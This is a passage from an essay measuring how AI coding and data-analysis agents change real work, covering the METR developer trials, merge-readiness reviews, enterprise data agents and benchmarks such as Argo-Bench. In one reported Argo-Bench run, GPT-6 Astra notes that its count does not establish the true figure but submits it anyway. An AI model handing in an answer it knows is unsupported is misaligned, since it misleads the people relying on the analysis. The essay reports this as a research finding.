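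A case from the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco does include approvals. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one senior engineer with four AI agents built a digital signature platform that the bank had planned as six three-week sprints for a team of four. The engineer delivered all five features in three sprints, in August and September 2025. Questions that crossed disciplines, such as whether a design met the security rules, took minutes instead of days of meetings. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute most of the time saved to these quicker answers rather than to faster coding.

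The 50% saving against the planned time overstates the gain in speed. The same team had historically finished four or five features in four sprints, so five features would usually have taken four or five sprints, and finishing them in three is a 25–40% reduction. The gain per engineer is far larger, roughly a factor of 5 to 7, because four engineers working for four or five sprints would have used 16 to 20 engineer-sprints, compared with three here. The paper's own effort figures are too inconsistent to use. It describes a fall from 8.93 to 2.2 hours per unit of complexity as a 51% reduction, when it would be 75%, and elsewhere gives 2.2 as the number of units completed per hour.

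Output per hour rose more than fivefold from the first sprint to the third, partly because the first sprint included setup work and partly because of how the bank scores different kinds of work. Lead time, the paper's measure of how long a piece of work takes to get through the process, stayed between 15 and 20 days in all three sprints. Vilas Boas and colleagues attribute this to fixed windows for acceptance testing, sign-offs by an accessibility specialist and hand-offs to other groups. The engineer got more done by running pieces of work in parallel, but each piece still had to wait for these steps.

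AI removed the waits for someone with the necessary knowledge, but not the waits for approvals the bank required. A better model would not shorten those unless the bank changed its rules. A bank has more such rules than most companies, so lead time at a start-up might fall as well.

This is one project, and the engineer who did the work was also one of the researchers. The engineer had four years' experience of the bank's systems and could judge what the agents produced. Vilas Boas and colleagues think few engineers have the necessary breadth, and they warn that the project would have stalled if the engineer had left. They would prefer two engineers and a part-time product strategist, but they haven't tested this, and it would bring back some of the coordination.

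People who ask colleagues less often may also find it harder to do so when they need to. Chow, Deng and colleagues gave 248 knowledge workers descriptions of work situations with and without AI (*AI-Induced Social Erosion*, 2026). Participants were less inclined to ask colleagues for help when AI was involved, especially with brainstorming. These are stated intentions about imagined situations, and fewer questions also mean fewer interruptions for colleagues. But Anthropic's Claude Code team noticed something similar in practice. Its engineering head, Fung, told Fortune (2026) that working mostly with agents had started to feel lonely, so the team added hackathons and pair-programming lunches to get people working together again.

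## Missing context, access and tools

Much of what a team knows about its software exists only in people's heads, so an AI tool can't use it. The tool may also lack access to the company's database, its internal libraries or the machines that run its tests. These gaps don't matter in a self-contained exercise, but in a real system the developer has to supply the missing context and do by hand whatever the tool can't.

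### One function inside a real system

Suppose the developer building the spreadsheet export asks a chatbot for a function that turns a list of transactions into a file. The chatbot writes one in under a minute that works on her sample, but she still has to fit it into the budgeting app.

The app stores amounts as whole numbers of cents. Nobody has written this rule down because everyone on the team knows it, so the first version of the export shows a $12.50 lunch as 1250. She has to notice the error, explain the rule in a new prompt and check the second version. The app also keeps transactions for accounts opened before 2015 in a separate table, which it reads through an old line of code that looks useless. She finds the line, pastes the code around it into the chat and explains why it has to stay. The company's own library for creating downloads is private and wasn't in the model's training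 data, so she looks up the documentation, pastes in the relevant page and corrects the function names that the model made up.

To test the export on realistic data, she requests permission to use a copy of the customer database and waits. She starts a test environment (a private copy of the app where mistakes do no harm), loads the data, runs the function and copies the error messages back into the chat. The company's security scanner then rejects an outside package that the model chose, so she replaces it. She also checks that customers can export only their own transactions. To put the feature into use, she changes the settings on the company's servers, turns the export on for a few customers and watches for errors.

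Permissions, testing, security checks and deployment would take up her time even if she wrote the function herself, so they limit the gain in the way Amdahl's law describes. The cents rule, the old table and the internal library can even make the tool slower than working by hand. She already knows them and would take them into account without thinking, but with the tool she has to put them into words and then check that the code handles them correctly.

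Say the function would take her 40 minutes by hand. The chatbot writes it in one minute, but she spends eight minutes explaining, five finding and pasting documentation, ten reading the result and ten repairing it. That is 34 minutes, a speedup of 1.18 instead of 40. If testing, security and deployment take an hour either way, the whole job falls from 100 minutes to 94, a speedup of 1.06.

### Three experiments, from an exercise to real projects

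Across three randomized experiments, the measured gain changed as the work became more realistic. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot finished 55.8% faster. *Dear Diary* (2024), which reviews this experiment before reporting on a later workplace trial, explains that they took 55.8% less time, which made them 2.26 times as fast. It also reports that the 95 participants were about as likely to finish with Copilot as without it.

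The exercise had none of the obstacles in the export example. The programmers didn't have to fit their server into older code, and they could see the automatic tests it had to pass. The model had probably also trained on code for many similar servers.

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group first. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The estimate is imprecise partly because a developer's output varies a lot from week to week, and partly because many people ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. The average gain among everyone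 offered Copilot was smaller than 26%, since that figure covers only those who used it.

In the third experiment, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers worked on projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bug fixes and features they wanted to work on, most of which would take about two hours, and estimated how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they chose their own tools, mostly Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

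| | Web server exercise | Three companies | Developers' own projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Spring 2022 | 2022–2023 | February–June 2025 |
| Participants | 95 | 4,867 | 16 |
| Work | One program set by the researchers | Normal jobs | 246 tasks the developers chose |
| Measure | Time to finish | Pull requests per week | Time to finish, including changes after review |
| Result with AI | 55.8% less time | 26% more pull requests | 19% more time |
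| As a factor | 2.26 | 1.26 | 0.84 |

The last row mixes different measures. Copilot could have led the company developers to split the same work into more pull requests, whereas METR's developers set their task list before they knew which tasks would allow AI. The tools also differ, but METR's developers had the most capable models of the three groups and the worst result, so model quality can't explain the decline.

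Experience probably explains part of it. At Microsoft, Copilot clearly raised output for recent hires and junior developers but not for senior or long-serving ones. METR's developers were all experts on their own projects, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Someone new to a codebase has to look up its rules anyway, so using a tool that lacks them adds little work. At the company with the doubling target, AI likewise brought a large gain in new projects and a small, uncertain one in older code.

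### Where the time went

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and kept the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and instead spent time prompting, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. Their screens were also idle for slightly longer. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

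If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, it takes 119 with it. Reviewing and waiting take up about 15 of those minutes, not counting time spent on prompts. The tool saved some time on typing and searching, but less than supervising it took.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated. Whether an unreliable tool is still worth trying depends on how much it costs to find out that an attempt has failed. Suppose a piece of work takes *T* minutes by hand. Prompting, waiting and checking take *m* minutes, and the result is usable with probability *q*. If it isn't, the developer does the work by hand after all. The expected time is then

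m + (1 − q) × T

The average time is less than *T* only if *m*, the time spent prompting and checking, is less than *q* × *T*. For a 30-minute piece of work with an acceptance rate *q* of 0.44, the limit is about 13 minutes. Ten minutes of prompting and checking lowers the average to 26.8 minutes, a speedup of 1.12, while 20 minutes raises it to 36.8. The acceptance rate overstates how much the tool helps, because every developer said they had to modify the AI code they accepted, and 56% said they often made major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all of it and started again by hand.

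Several participants traced failures to knowledge that wasn't in the code. One compared the AI to a new contributor who "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, but found such things very hard to explain to the model. The tool was more useful when the developer lacked knowledge. One estimated that it saved three hours on Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code), which they had never used before. For another, it found a helper function in their own project that they hadn't known about.

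Inexperience with the tools could explain the result, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The one developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI. But a second developer later told the researchers about having misreported their experience and belonging in the same group. Including that developer lowered the group's average gain from roughly 25% to about zero. Two developers are too few to show whether experience with Cursor makes the difference.

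With 16 participants, the trial is also weak evidence about which causes mattered most. Becker and colleagues found evidence that five of 21 possible factors contributed to the slowdown. Three were the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, and knowledge that nobody had written down. The other two were the AI's low reliability and the developers' overconfidence in it, which may have led them to use it even where it slowed them down.

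### The 2026 follow-up

All three experiments tested older tools. In the first two, Copilot was only an autocomplete tool. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the agent in METR's trial was limited, and developers supervised it as it worked.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new developers joined from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. They did more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.22, with a plausible range from 38% less time to 9% more. Among the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with a range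 from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, but the returning developers' figure went from 19% longer to 18% shorter. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, mistakenly describes their estimate as essentially unchanged.

METR (2026) thinks the true gains are probably larger than these estimates, partly because some developers declined to take part. In addition, between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand.

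The measured speedup can depend heavily on which tasks a developer submits. Suppose she has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and two with AI. If she submits only the first eight, the measured speedup is 1.11. Over all ten, the time falls from 56 hours to 18.4, a speedup of 3.0. The larger figure could exaggerate the tool's value, though, because she might never have done the two long tasks without AI.

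There were also problems with the tasks that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them. Some said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions. METR concludes from conversations with participants that speedups had probably grown since early 2025, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of how much. One alternative it listed was to give everyone the same fixed task, as its pilot with Fable 5 later did. That prevents people from holding tasks back, but it excludes work on the real projects that made the 2025 trial informative.

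### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to merge

Most benchmarks of coding agents use automatic tests to decide whether an agent has finished. To check how much work remains after that point, METR (2025) had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on 18 tasks from two of the projects in METR's first trial. The agent's code passed the tests written for the original human solution 38% of the time.

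METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests by hand, including four that had passed the tests. None was ready to merge. The four that passed all needed more tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one didn't work properly despite passing. The staff estimated an average repair time of 26 minutes for those four and 42 minutes for all 15. The original developers had needed about 78 minutes per task, so someone who repaired the agent's work instead of starting from scratch could expect a speedup of at most about 1.9 times. Writing the instructions and reading the code would reduce that further.

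These estimates are rough, and both projects have unusually strict standards. A larger test in March 2026 used SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. METR (2026) had four active maintainers of three of those projects review 296 pull requests from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers, who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code, could accept each change or ask for revisions.

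Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. Scores based on their decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's own scores.

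The reasons for rejection changed as the models improved. Claude 4 Opus was barely more likely than Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce code that maintainers would merge, but many more of its failures involved only code quality, such as ignoring the project's style. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality. A developer can usually fix poor style faster than code that doesn't solve the problem, so the repair work probably shrank faster than the rejection rate did.

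The comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage because each model had a single attempt and could not respond to comments, as human contributors normally do. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. However, METR also told the maintainers not to mark code down for missing tests, which favors the AI.

Automatic tests can also reject good code. OpenAI notes that open-source developers wrote their issues and tests to collaborate with each other, often over long discussions, so the tests may require details missing from the problem description. METR found only one such case among the 27 problems it checked for this, so here the tests were far more often too lenient than too strict.

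The same caution applies to the time horizons METR calculates from its benchmarks. In a January 2026 note, one of the researchers behind METR's measure explains that the tasks are well defined and need little prior knowledge of a codebase, and that a horizon of several hours doesn't mean people can hand over any task of that length. Even if a better agent needs help half as often, the human work may not halve, because the remaining failures are more complicated.

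### Developers in large companies

Companies have more private code, internal tools and rules than most open projects. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 people at a technology company in May 2025 for *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*. About 88% felt more productive with AI, although people's estimates of their own speed are often wrong. Most kept some of the code the tools generated, but many kept only a quarter to half of it. Staff in every division wanted correct code above all. Those in research also cared about fitting the tools to particular codebases and fields, such as quantum computing.

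Company records suggest that the repair work often comes after the developer has submitted the code. At the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied, a larger share of code changes needed revision after the firms adopted agents, and reviewers left more comments. *Vibe Coding* reports a similar pattern among 22,000 developers, using data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The growth in incidents is the most worrying, because code that passes tests but fails for customers costs far more to fix than code that a reviewer sends back. However, Faros AI's customers may not be typical, and the data can't show that AI caused these increases.

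### What agents with direct access have changed

Agents open files and run commands themselves, so developers no longer have to copy error messages into a chat. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of how much this saves. In the study, 20 students who regularly used Copilot worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with an agent called OpenHands. The tasks included fixing bugs and adding features in real projects, and the researchers chose problems that agents of the time couldn't solve alone.

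The students' task correctness rose 35% on average with the agent, and they spent about half as much of their own time. Most of that saving came from the agent setting up complicated environments and finding its own bugs. But the students had more trouble understanding what the agent had done.

As of late 2026, companies can also connect agents to issue trackers, internal documentation and databases through connectors that follow a shared standard, such as the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in 2024. The table uses the steps from the export example. The exact division of work depends on how much each company allows agents to do.

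| Step | What an agent with access can do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten conventions | Copy patterns from the existing code and follow written rules | Write down the rules and the reasons for them |
| Old code | Search the whole project and its history | Say which odd cases still matter |
| Permissions | Use the access it has | Decide what it may see and change |
| Internal tools | Read the documentation and run connected tools | Connect the tools and keep the documentation correct |
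| Test environment | Build it, run the tests, read the errors and try again | Judge whether the tests cover what matters |
| Security checks | Run the scanner and fix what it reports | Decide whether to accept the remaining risks |
| Deployment | Prepare the release and sometimes carry it out | Approve it and answer for failures |

Agents have taken over most of the fetching, pasting and running. A better model would not speed up much of what remains, as with the approvals at Itaú Unibanco. If an agent needs customers' financial records to test the export, someone with authority over those records has to agree. Giving the agent wide access would save time, but a mistake could then do more damage.

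Developers can tell AI tools about a project's unwritten rules by adding instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links such files to a smaller loss of code quality after projects adopt agents. Teams that write their rules down may be more careful in other ways too, so the files might not be the cause. But writing a rule down takes only a few minutes and saves developers from explaining it in every prompt.

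Where the code is well documented and open to the agent, the gains can be very large. The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 merged pull requests in the public repository for OpenAI's Codex from April 2025 to June 2026. It used three AI models to estimate how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor merged work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI. These model estimates measure effort rather than value. The repository's developers are also presumably among the most skilled users of the tool they are building.

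Messier work is harder to hand over to AI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two named in the title, which lead its index of AI capabilities. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) looked at developers' actual work instead of set tasks and found no increase in finished work with higher-scoring models. That result would be expected if missing context, access and approvals hold the work back, but it could also mean that the work improved in ways that a count of finished pieces doesn't capture.

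## A data science project from question to decision

Data scientists face most of the same obstacles as software developers, but they usually deliver an answer rather than a program. Suppose the company behind the budgeting app is losing subscribers, and the head of product asks a data scientist why. He will use her answer to choose a response, such as lowering the price or changing how new customers get started.

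Say the project takes her 60 hands-on hours without AI. She spends 10 on framing the question, 10 on finding the data and getting access to it, 14 on cleaning and joining it, 10 on models and charts, 8 on checking the results with people who know the data, and 8 on presenting and revising.

These hours are invented, but data scientists report spending much of their time getting data ready. Kandel, Paepcke and colleagues (2012), in *Enterprise Data Analysis and Visualization*, interviewed 35 analysts at 25 organizations. One said they spent more than half their time integrating, cleaning and transforming data. Akimov, Nwadike and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 survey of 2,414 people by the software company Anaconda, in which data preparation and data cleaning ranked as the two most time-consuming tasks, ahead of training or deploying models. They also cite a survey for the company Monte Carlo,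 in which data engineers spent about 40% of their week on data-quality problems. Monte Carlo sells tools for such problems, and data engineers, who build the systems that supply data, probably see more of them than analysts do.

### Framing the question

"Why are customers leaving?" is too vague to answer from a database. Suppose the app has 10,000 paying subscribers. In one month 300 cancel, and another 200 stop paying because their card fails, of whom 120 update the card and come back within a few weeks. The share of customers who left, usually called the churn rate, is 3% if the data scientist counts only cancellations, 5% if she also counts the failed payments, and 3.8% if she then leaves out the people who came back. She may need to study only cancellations if the head of product is thinking about the price. If he could also pay for better card reminders, she needs the failed payments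 too. So she needs to know what he might do with the answer, which he may not have worked out yet.

An AI tool can list likely causes, propose definitions and draft a plan in minutes. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent for OpenAI's staff that also asks for clarification when a request is incomplete. If nobody replies, it uses a sensible default, such as the last seven or 30 days for a question about growth. This keeps the work moving, but a default definition of churn could settle the project's most important choice without anyone discussing it.

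An agent can also do good statistics but pursue the wrong goal. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati et al., 2026) tests AI agents on a simulated New York food delivery company with 81 million orders. In one group of tasks, the agents had to cut $9.6 million from the bonuses the company pays its couriers. GPT-6 Astra carefully estimated where bonuses bought the fewest extra hours of work and cut them there. But the company pays bonuses mainly to avoid paying higher surge rates, so the plan lost $86,281, while an equal cut everywhere would have saved $400,000. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same prompt, worked out how bonuses and surge pay were related and saved $3.09 million of a possible $3.12 million.

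The average score on these tasks rose from 18.5 to 61.7 out of 100 when the prompt stated what the bonuses were for and that the company had randomly withheld some of them. Mentioning the withheld bonuses also told the agents where to look in the data, so the purpose alone explains only part of the gain. Still, the person asking could have supplied both facts in two sentences.

Researchers have paid little attention to the step of defining the problem. Chintakunta, Nascimento and Guimaraes (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Data Science Lifecycle*, sorted studies by project stage and found 41 on data analysis but only three on problem definition. Another review, *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), calls turning business goals into analytical questions one of the most persistent bottlenecks.

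### Finding the data and getting access

Next the data scientist has to find out where the company records cancellations, payments, app use and support requests. OpenAI has about 70,000 datasets, and one employee described spending "tons of time" working out how similar tables differ, since only some include logged-out users. OpenAI's in-house agent searches table descriptions, past queries, company documents and the code that produces each table. It also saves corrections from earlier conversations. In one example, it answered a question about daily users in 82 seconds with those corrections, but was still working after 22 minutes without them. According to VentureBeat, a revenue comparison that used to take a finance analyst at OpenAI hours now takes minutes.

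The agent can only find what someone has recorded. A data scientist writing for Towards Data Science describes undocumented knowledge as a bottleneck for everyone outside the data team. In that writer's experience, asking a database questions in plain English worked only for a small set of well-documented tables. The article covers older tools than OpenAI's, but OpenAI also had to collect descriptions from experts before its agent worked well. AI can write some of this documentation. The data scientist's team has Cursor draft it for new tables and reports that the quality is high.

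A better agent still needs permission to read a table. OpenAI's agent can query only the tables that its user may already read. If a table is off limits, the agent says so or uses another table that the user can read. A substitute table could mislead our data scientist if, for example, it left out customers who subscribe through Apple's App Store. Her request for payment records may take several days to be approved, which adds to the elapsed time but adds little to her 60 hours.

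### Cleaning and joining

The payments system may list a customer as 10452 and the support system as CUST-0010452. The data scientist has to reconcile these IDs before she can *join* the tables, that is, match the rows that refer to the same customer. Some customers have two accounts, and many gave their reason for leaving in a sentence of free text. Agents can quickly write the code for all this, run it and fix whatever fails. They need the raw tables and an explanation of any odd values, such as a price of zero that marks an employee's account.

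For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) spent about two months interviewing six companies that were building data agents and analysing the interviews. Four difficulties came up repeatedly: data was spread over several databases, identifiers didn't match, answers had to be extracted from text, and some questions required knowledge that wasn't in the data. The researchers then altered public datasets to include these problems and wrote 104 questions about the data. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in Codex, answered 57% correctly on the first attempt.

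About nine in ten wrong answers came from a faulty plan or faulty code, and only about one in ten from choosing the wrong data. To pull facts out of text, the agents nearly always wrote fixed search patterns. One pattern that looked for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE", so it mislabelled patients. No agent correctly answered any question about a set of patents, whose dates appear in many forms, such as "March the 18th, 2019". An AI model sorted the errors into types. When one of the researchers checked 30 of its labels, only two-thirds matched exactly, but the human labels put the types in the same order of frequency.

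### Errors that don't stop the program

Suppose the data scientist wants to know whether people who contact support are more likely to leave. In a sample of 1,000 customers, the 100 who left had each sent three support requests, and the other 900 had each sent one. When she joins the customer table to the support table, she gets one row per request, so 300 of the 1,200 rows belong to people who left. If she forgets to count each customer only once, she gets a churn rate of 25% instead of 10%. The query runs normally, and she can't tell from the 25% alone that it is wrong. If she had misspelled a column name, the query would have stopped immediately with an error naming the column.

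A wrong definition is even harder to notice, because the code contains no mistake. All three churn rates in the earlier example come from correct queries. A developer can often test a function on inputs whose correct output she knows, but a data scientist does an analysis because nobody knows the answer. She can check parts of it, such as whether a join changed the number of customers, but only if she thinks to. In an example from the blog Marginally Interesting (2026), a feature had missing values in 20% of cases, and the code skipped those cases, which made the model look more accurate than it was.

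One task in Argo-Bench shows how a wrong answer can look almost right. The agents had to work out whether discount offers had paid off, separately for members of the company's subscription programme and for everyone else. A member whose card is declined keeps the benefits for seven days and then loses them, but the contract stays on the books for weeks. At least 24 runs used the contract dates to decide who was a member, and seven of those got every other figure right to within a few dollars. The three successful runs used the billing history instead and checked the result against the orders that had received a member benefit. One of them had started with the contract dates, found 1,057 orders that didn't fit, and started over.

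People who use AI for analysis often rely on checks that would miss such errors. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), 527 researchers who write code, most of them at American universities, described one task they had done with AI and how they judged the result. Of these, 52.8% said they ran the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Running the code would catch the misspelled column but not the 25% churn rate. Many also inspected the output, which helps when the person knows roughly what the number should be. Some of the researchers probably did checks they didn't mention, and company analysts may have stricter habits.

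### Models and charts

Once the data scientist has a clean table with one row per customer, AI can do most of the next step. Akimov and colleagues built a system of six cooperating agents. In 30 minutes, it found the main factors linked to churn in a bank's customer data and suggested ways to keep customers. It started from a dataset that someone had already assembled, so the 30 minutes don't include the steps that take up most of the 60-hour project.

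A person still has to judge the system's results. The system tests possible explanations one at a time and keeps any that pass a common statistical threshold, which a chance pattern passes one time in 20. If it tested 20 unrelated explanations that were all wrong, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. Even a real pattern may not be a cause. In one of the paper's examples, active customers leave less often, but people may stop using an account because they have already decided to leave. Getting them to log in more often would then not make them stay. To find out whether it does, the company could send reminders to a random half of its customers and compare the two groups, which would take weeks however fast the analysis was.

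Forecasts have a similar weakness. In Argo-Bench, agents' 80% forecast ranges contained the true value only 44.8% of the time. A manager who trusted these ranges would be too confident about next month's subscriber numbers.

Hughes and Alexander (2026) tested models on 40 complete data science projects. Most recent models did well on structured tasks but differed considerably on tasks that needed judgment. Hughes and Alexander conclude that AI could approximate an entry-level data scientist on routine work, though someone has to verify the results.

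### Checking, presenting and revising

Before presenting anything, the data scientist shows her results to people who know the data. The engineer who looks after payments may remember that the app failed to record cancellations for a week in March. An agent can compare her figures with earlier reports and search company documents for such events. When someone at OpenAI asked why use of a feature had dipped in December, the in-house agent was able to trace the dip to a logging fault that began on November 13 because the fault had left a written record.

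When the data is incomplete, an agent may notice the problem and still give the wrong number. In one Argo-Bench task, agents had to find how many location reports the couriers' app had sent each month. The database kept only hourly reports from idle couriers, though the app sent them every half hour. In 46 of 47 completed runs, the answers were wrong for all twelve months. GPT-6 Astra wrote that its count didn't establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted it anyway. A colleague who knew the app could have supplied the missing fact in a minute.

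AI may also leave these colleagues with more to do. Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues (2026), in *From Overload to Insights*, studied how visiting scientists analyse data at European XFEL, an X-ray research facility in Germany. Staff there already spent time working out what visitors wanted from their data. They expected an AI agent to answer many technical questions but warned that visitors might start asking staff to fix the agent's code. Fuchs and colleagues tried only prototypes, so this is the staff's forecast.

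In the last step, AI can draft the slides, redraw the charts and answer follow-up questions within minutes. But the head of product may see the results and realise he cares only about customers in their first month. *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, an essay on testing AI products, notes that people often don't know what they want until they see some output. A fast tool lets the data scientist bring him a rough version on the second day, before she has spent 40 hours analysing the wrong customers, though a count of hours saved on each task doesn't capture this benefit.

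One wrong answer can also use up the time saved. The data scientist's article in Towards Data Science warns that if an AI tool for querying data fails even once, people stop trusting it and ask the analyst to validate its queries. The analyst then has to read and rewrite each query, which the article says nearly doubles the work.

### Adding up the 60 hours

Suppose AI halves the cleaning time and makes the modelling four times faster. That saves 7 hours of cleaning and 7.5 hours of modelling, so the project takes 45.5 hours instead of 60, which is 1.3 times as fast. The last column shows the result if AI also cuts the time for framing and checking by a quarter each.

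| Step | Hours without AI | AI for cleaning and modelling | AI for framing and checking too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Finding data and getting access | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cleaning and joining | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Models and charts | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Checking with people who know the data | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Presenting and revising | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 45.5 | 41 |
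| Speedup | 1 | 1.32 | 1.46 |

As Amdahl's law implies, the 36 hours outside cleaning and modelling now matter most. Making the modelling instant would save only another 2.5 hours, while cutting the time spent on framing and checking by a quarter would save 4.5. If an agent like OpenAI's also halved the time spent finding data, the project's total would fall to 36 hours, an overall speedup of 1.67 times.

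Even frequent mistakes may not cancel out the time AI saves. Suppose the data scientist learns at the presentation that a join was wrong and has to repeat the cleaning, modelling and checking. With AI for cleaning and modelling, the repeat takes 17.5 hours and brings the project to 63, compared with 60 by hand without the error. Repeating the same steps by hand would take 32 hours, so if one in ten projects done by hand needed it, the average by hand would be 63.2 hours. The tool would then save a little time even if every project that used it had to repeat those steps once.

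The greater danger is an error that nobody finds. If the company cuts its price because of an incorrect 25% churn rate, it could lose far more than 14.5 hours are worth. A faster analysis that leads to the wrong decision lowers job productivity.

### How agents score on company data

The assumed speedups depend on agents doing the work reliably, and their benchmark scores vary enormously.

| Benchmark | What the agents work on | Best score |
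|---|---|---|
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 547 questions on 152 databases, mostly public data | 96.7% |
| Data Agent Benchmark (Ma and colleagues) | 104 questions on altered public data, each spanning several databases | 57% on the first attempt |
| Argo-Bench | 210 tasks in one simulated company with 235 tables | 34.8% solved |

The 96.7% score, from September 2026, is up from 23.8% when the benchmark came out. But XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* supplies well-prepared documentation with its data, and many companies lack such documentation. An audit that Tomitsuka and colleagues cite found errors in 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow's released answer queries. Unless most of those errors leave the final answer unchanged, a system can score 96.7% only by matching many wrong answers.

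The 57% figure has the opposite problem, because Ma and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and damaged the data. The models they tested are also no longer the newest. But they counted any response that contained the right answer as correct, even if it also contained wrong ones.

Argo-Bench is the closest of the three to a whole analysis, since agents have to act on what they find, for example by banning accounts or setting budgets. The 34.8% is the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 14 models from September 2026, scored at least 95 out of 100. Its average score was 59.5. The simulated database is tidier than a real one, with no outdated tables that contradict current ones. Consultants who helped design it called this the biggest difference from their customers' systems. But the agents start without the definitions and notes that a company could give them,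 so the score could overstate or understate how well they would do real work. Tomitsuka and colleagues, who work for the data analysis company TextQL, say the benchmark compares agents and doesn't estimate how they would do in a real company.

Two other benchmarks add little evidence about current models. BEAVER uses private company databases. Ma and colleagues call the results on it abysmal, but those results date from 2024, and an early release contained faulty data. Adyen and Hugging Face have stopped validating new entries to their *DABStep Leaderboard*, which covers about 450 analysis questions, while they prepare a second version.

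Written context can raise these scores substantially. When Anthropic tested Claude on questions from its own business, Claude answered 21% correctly without extra help and more than 95% once staff had written files explaining the company's data and methods (InfoQ, 2026). *Self-service data analytics in Slack* (Peng and Zhao, 2026) also credits a central set of agreed metric definitions and a collection of test questions. Claude now reportedly handles 95% of Anthropic's business analytics queries, which leaves staff more time for forecasting and causal analysis (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude automates 95% of analytics queries*).

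Anthropic, which sells Claude, measured the accuracy itself. Even at 95% accuracy, a report that relies on ten such answers would have all ten right only about 60% of the time, if the errors are independent. Ma and colleagues found that descriptions and hints changed their agents' accuracy by at most five percentage points. Both results could be right. Most of the datasets Ma and colleagues used have only two to six tables, so their agents rarely chose the wrong table, and most of their failures came in cleaning the data. At Anthropic, the main difficulty was probably finding the right table and definition, and written context supplies that information.

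No one seems to have run field experiments with analysts like those with developers at Microsoft and Accenture. The closest is *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which recruited more than 500 managers, consultants and data analysts, mostly online, and randomly gave them one of 13 AI models or none. Participants did assigned tasks from their profession, so the experiment can measure task speedups but not time spent waiting for access or agreeing on a definition. People's own impressions are a poor substitute. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), the best predictor of how productive scientists felt with AI was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once.

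### A 40-hour week in under ten hours

Some practitioners expect a speedup far greater than 1.3. In the essay *LLMs Already Outperform Data Scientists*, a writer who last worked as a data scientist in 2023 estimates that the same 40-hour job would now take under ten hours with Claude Code, including meetings and email.

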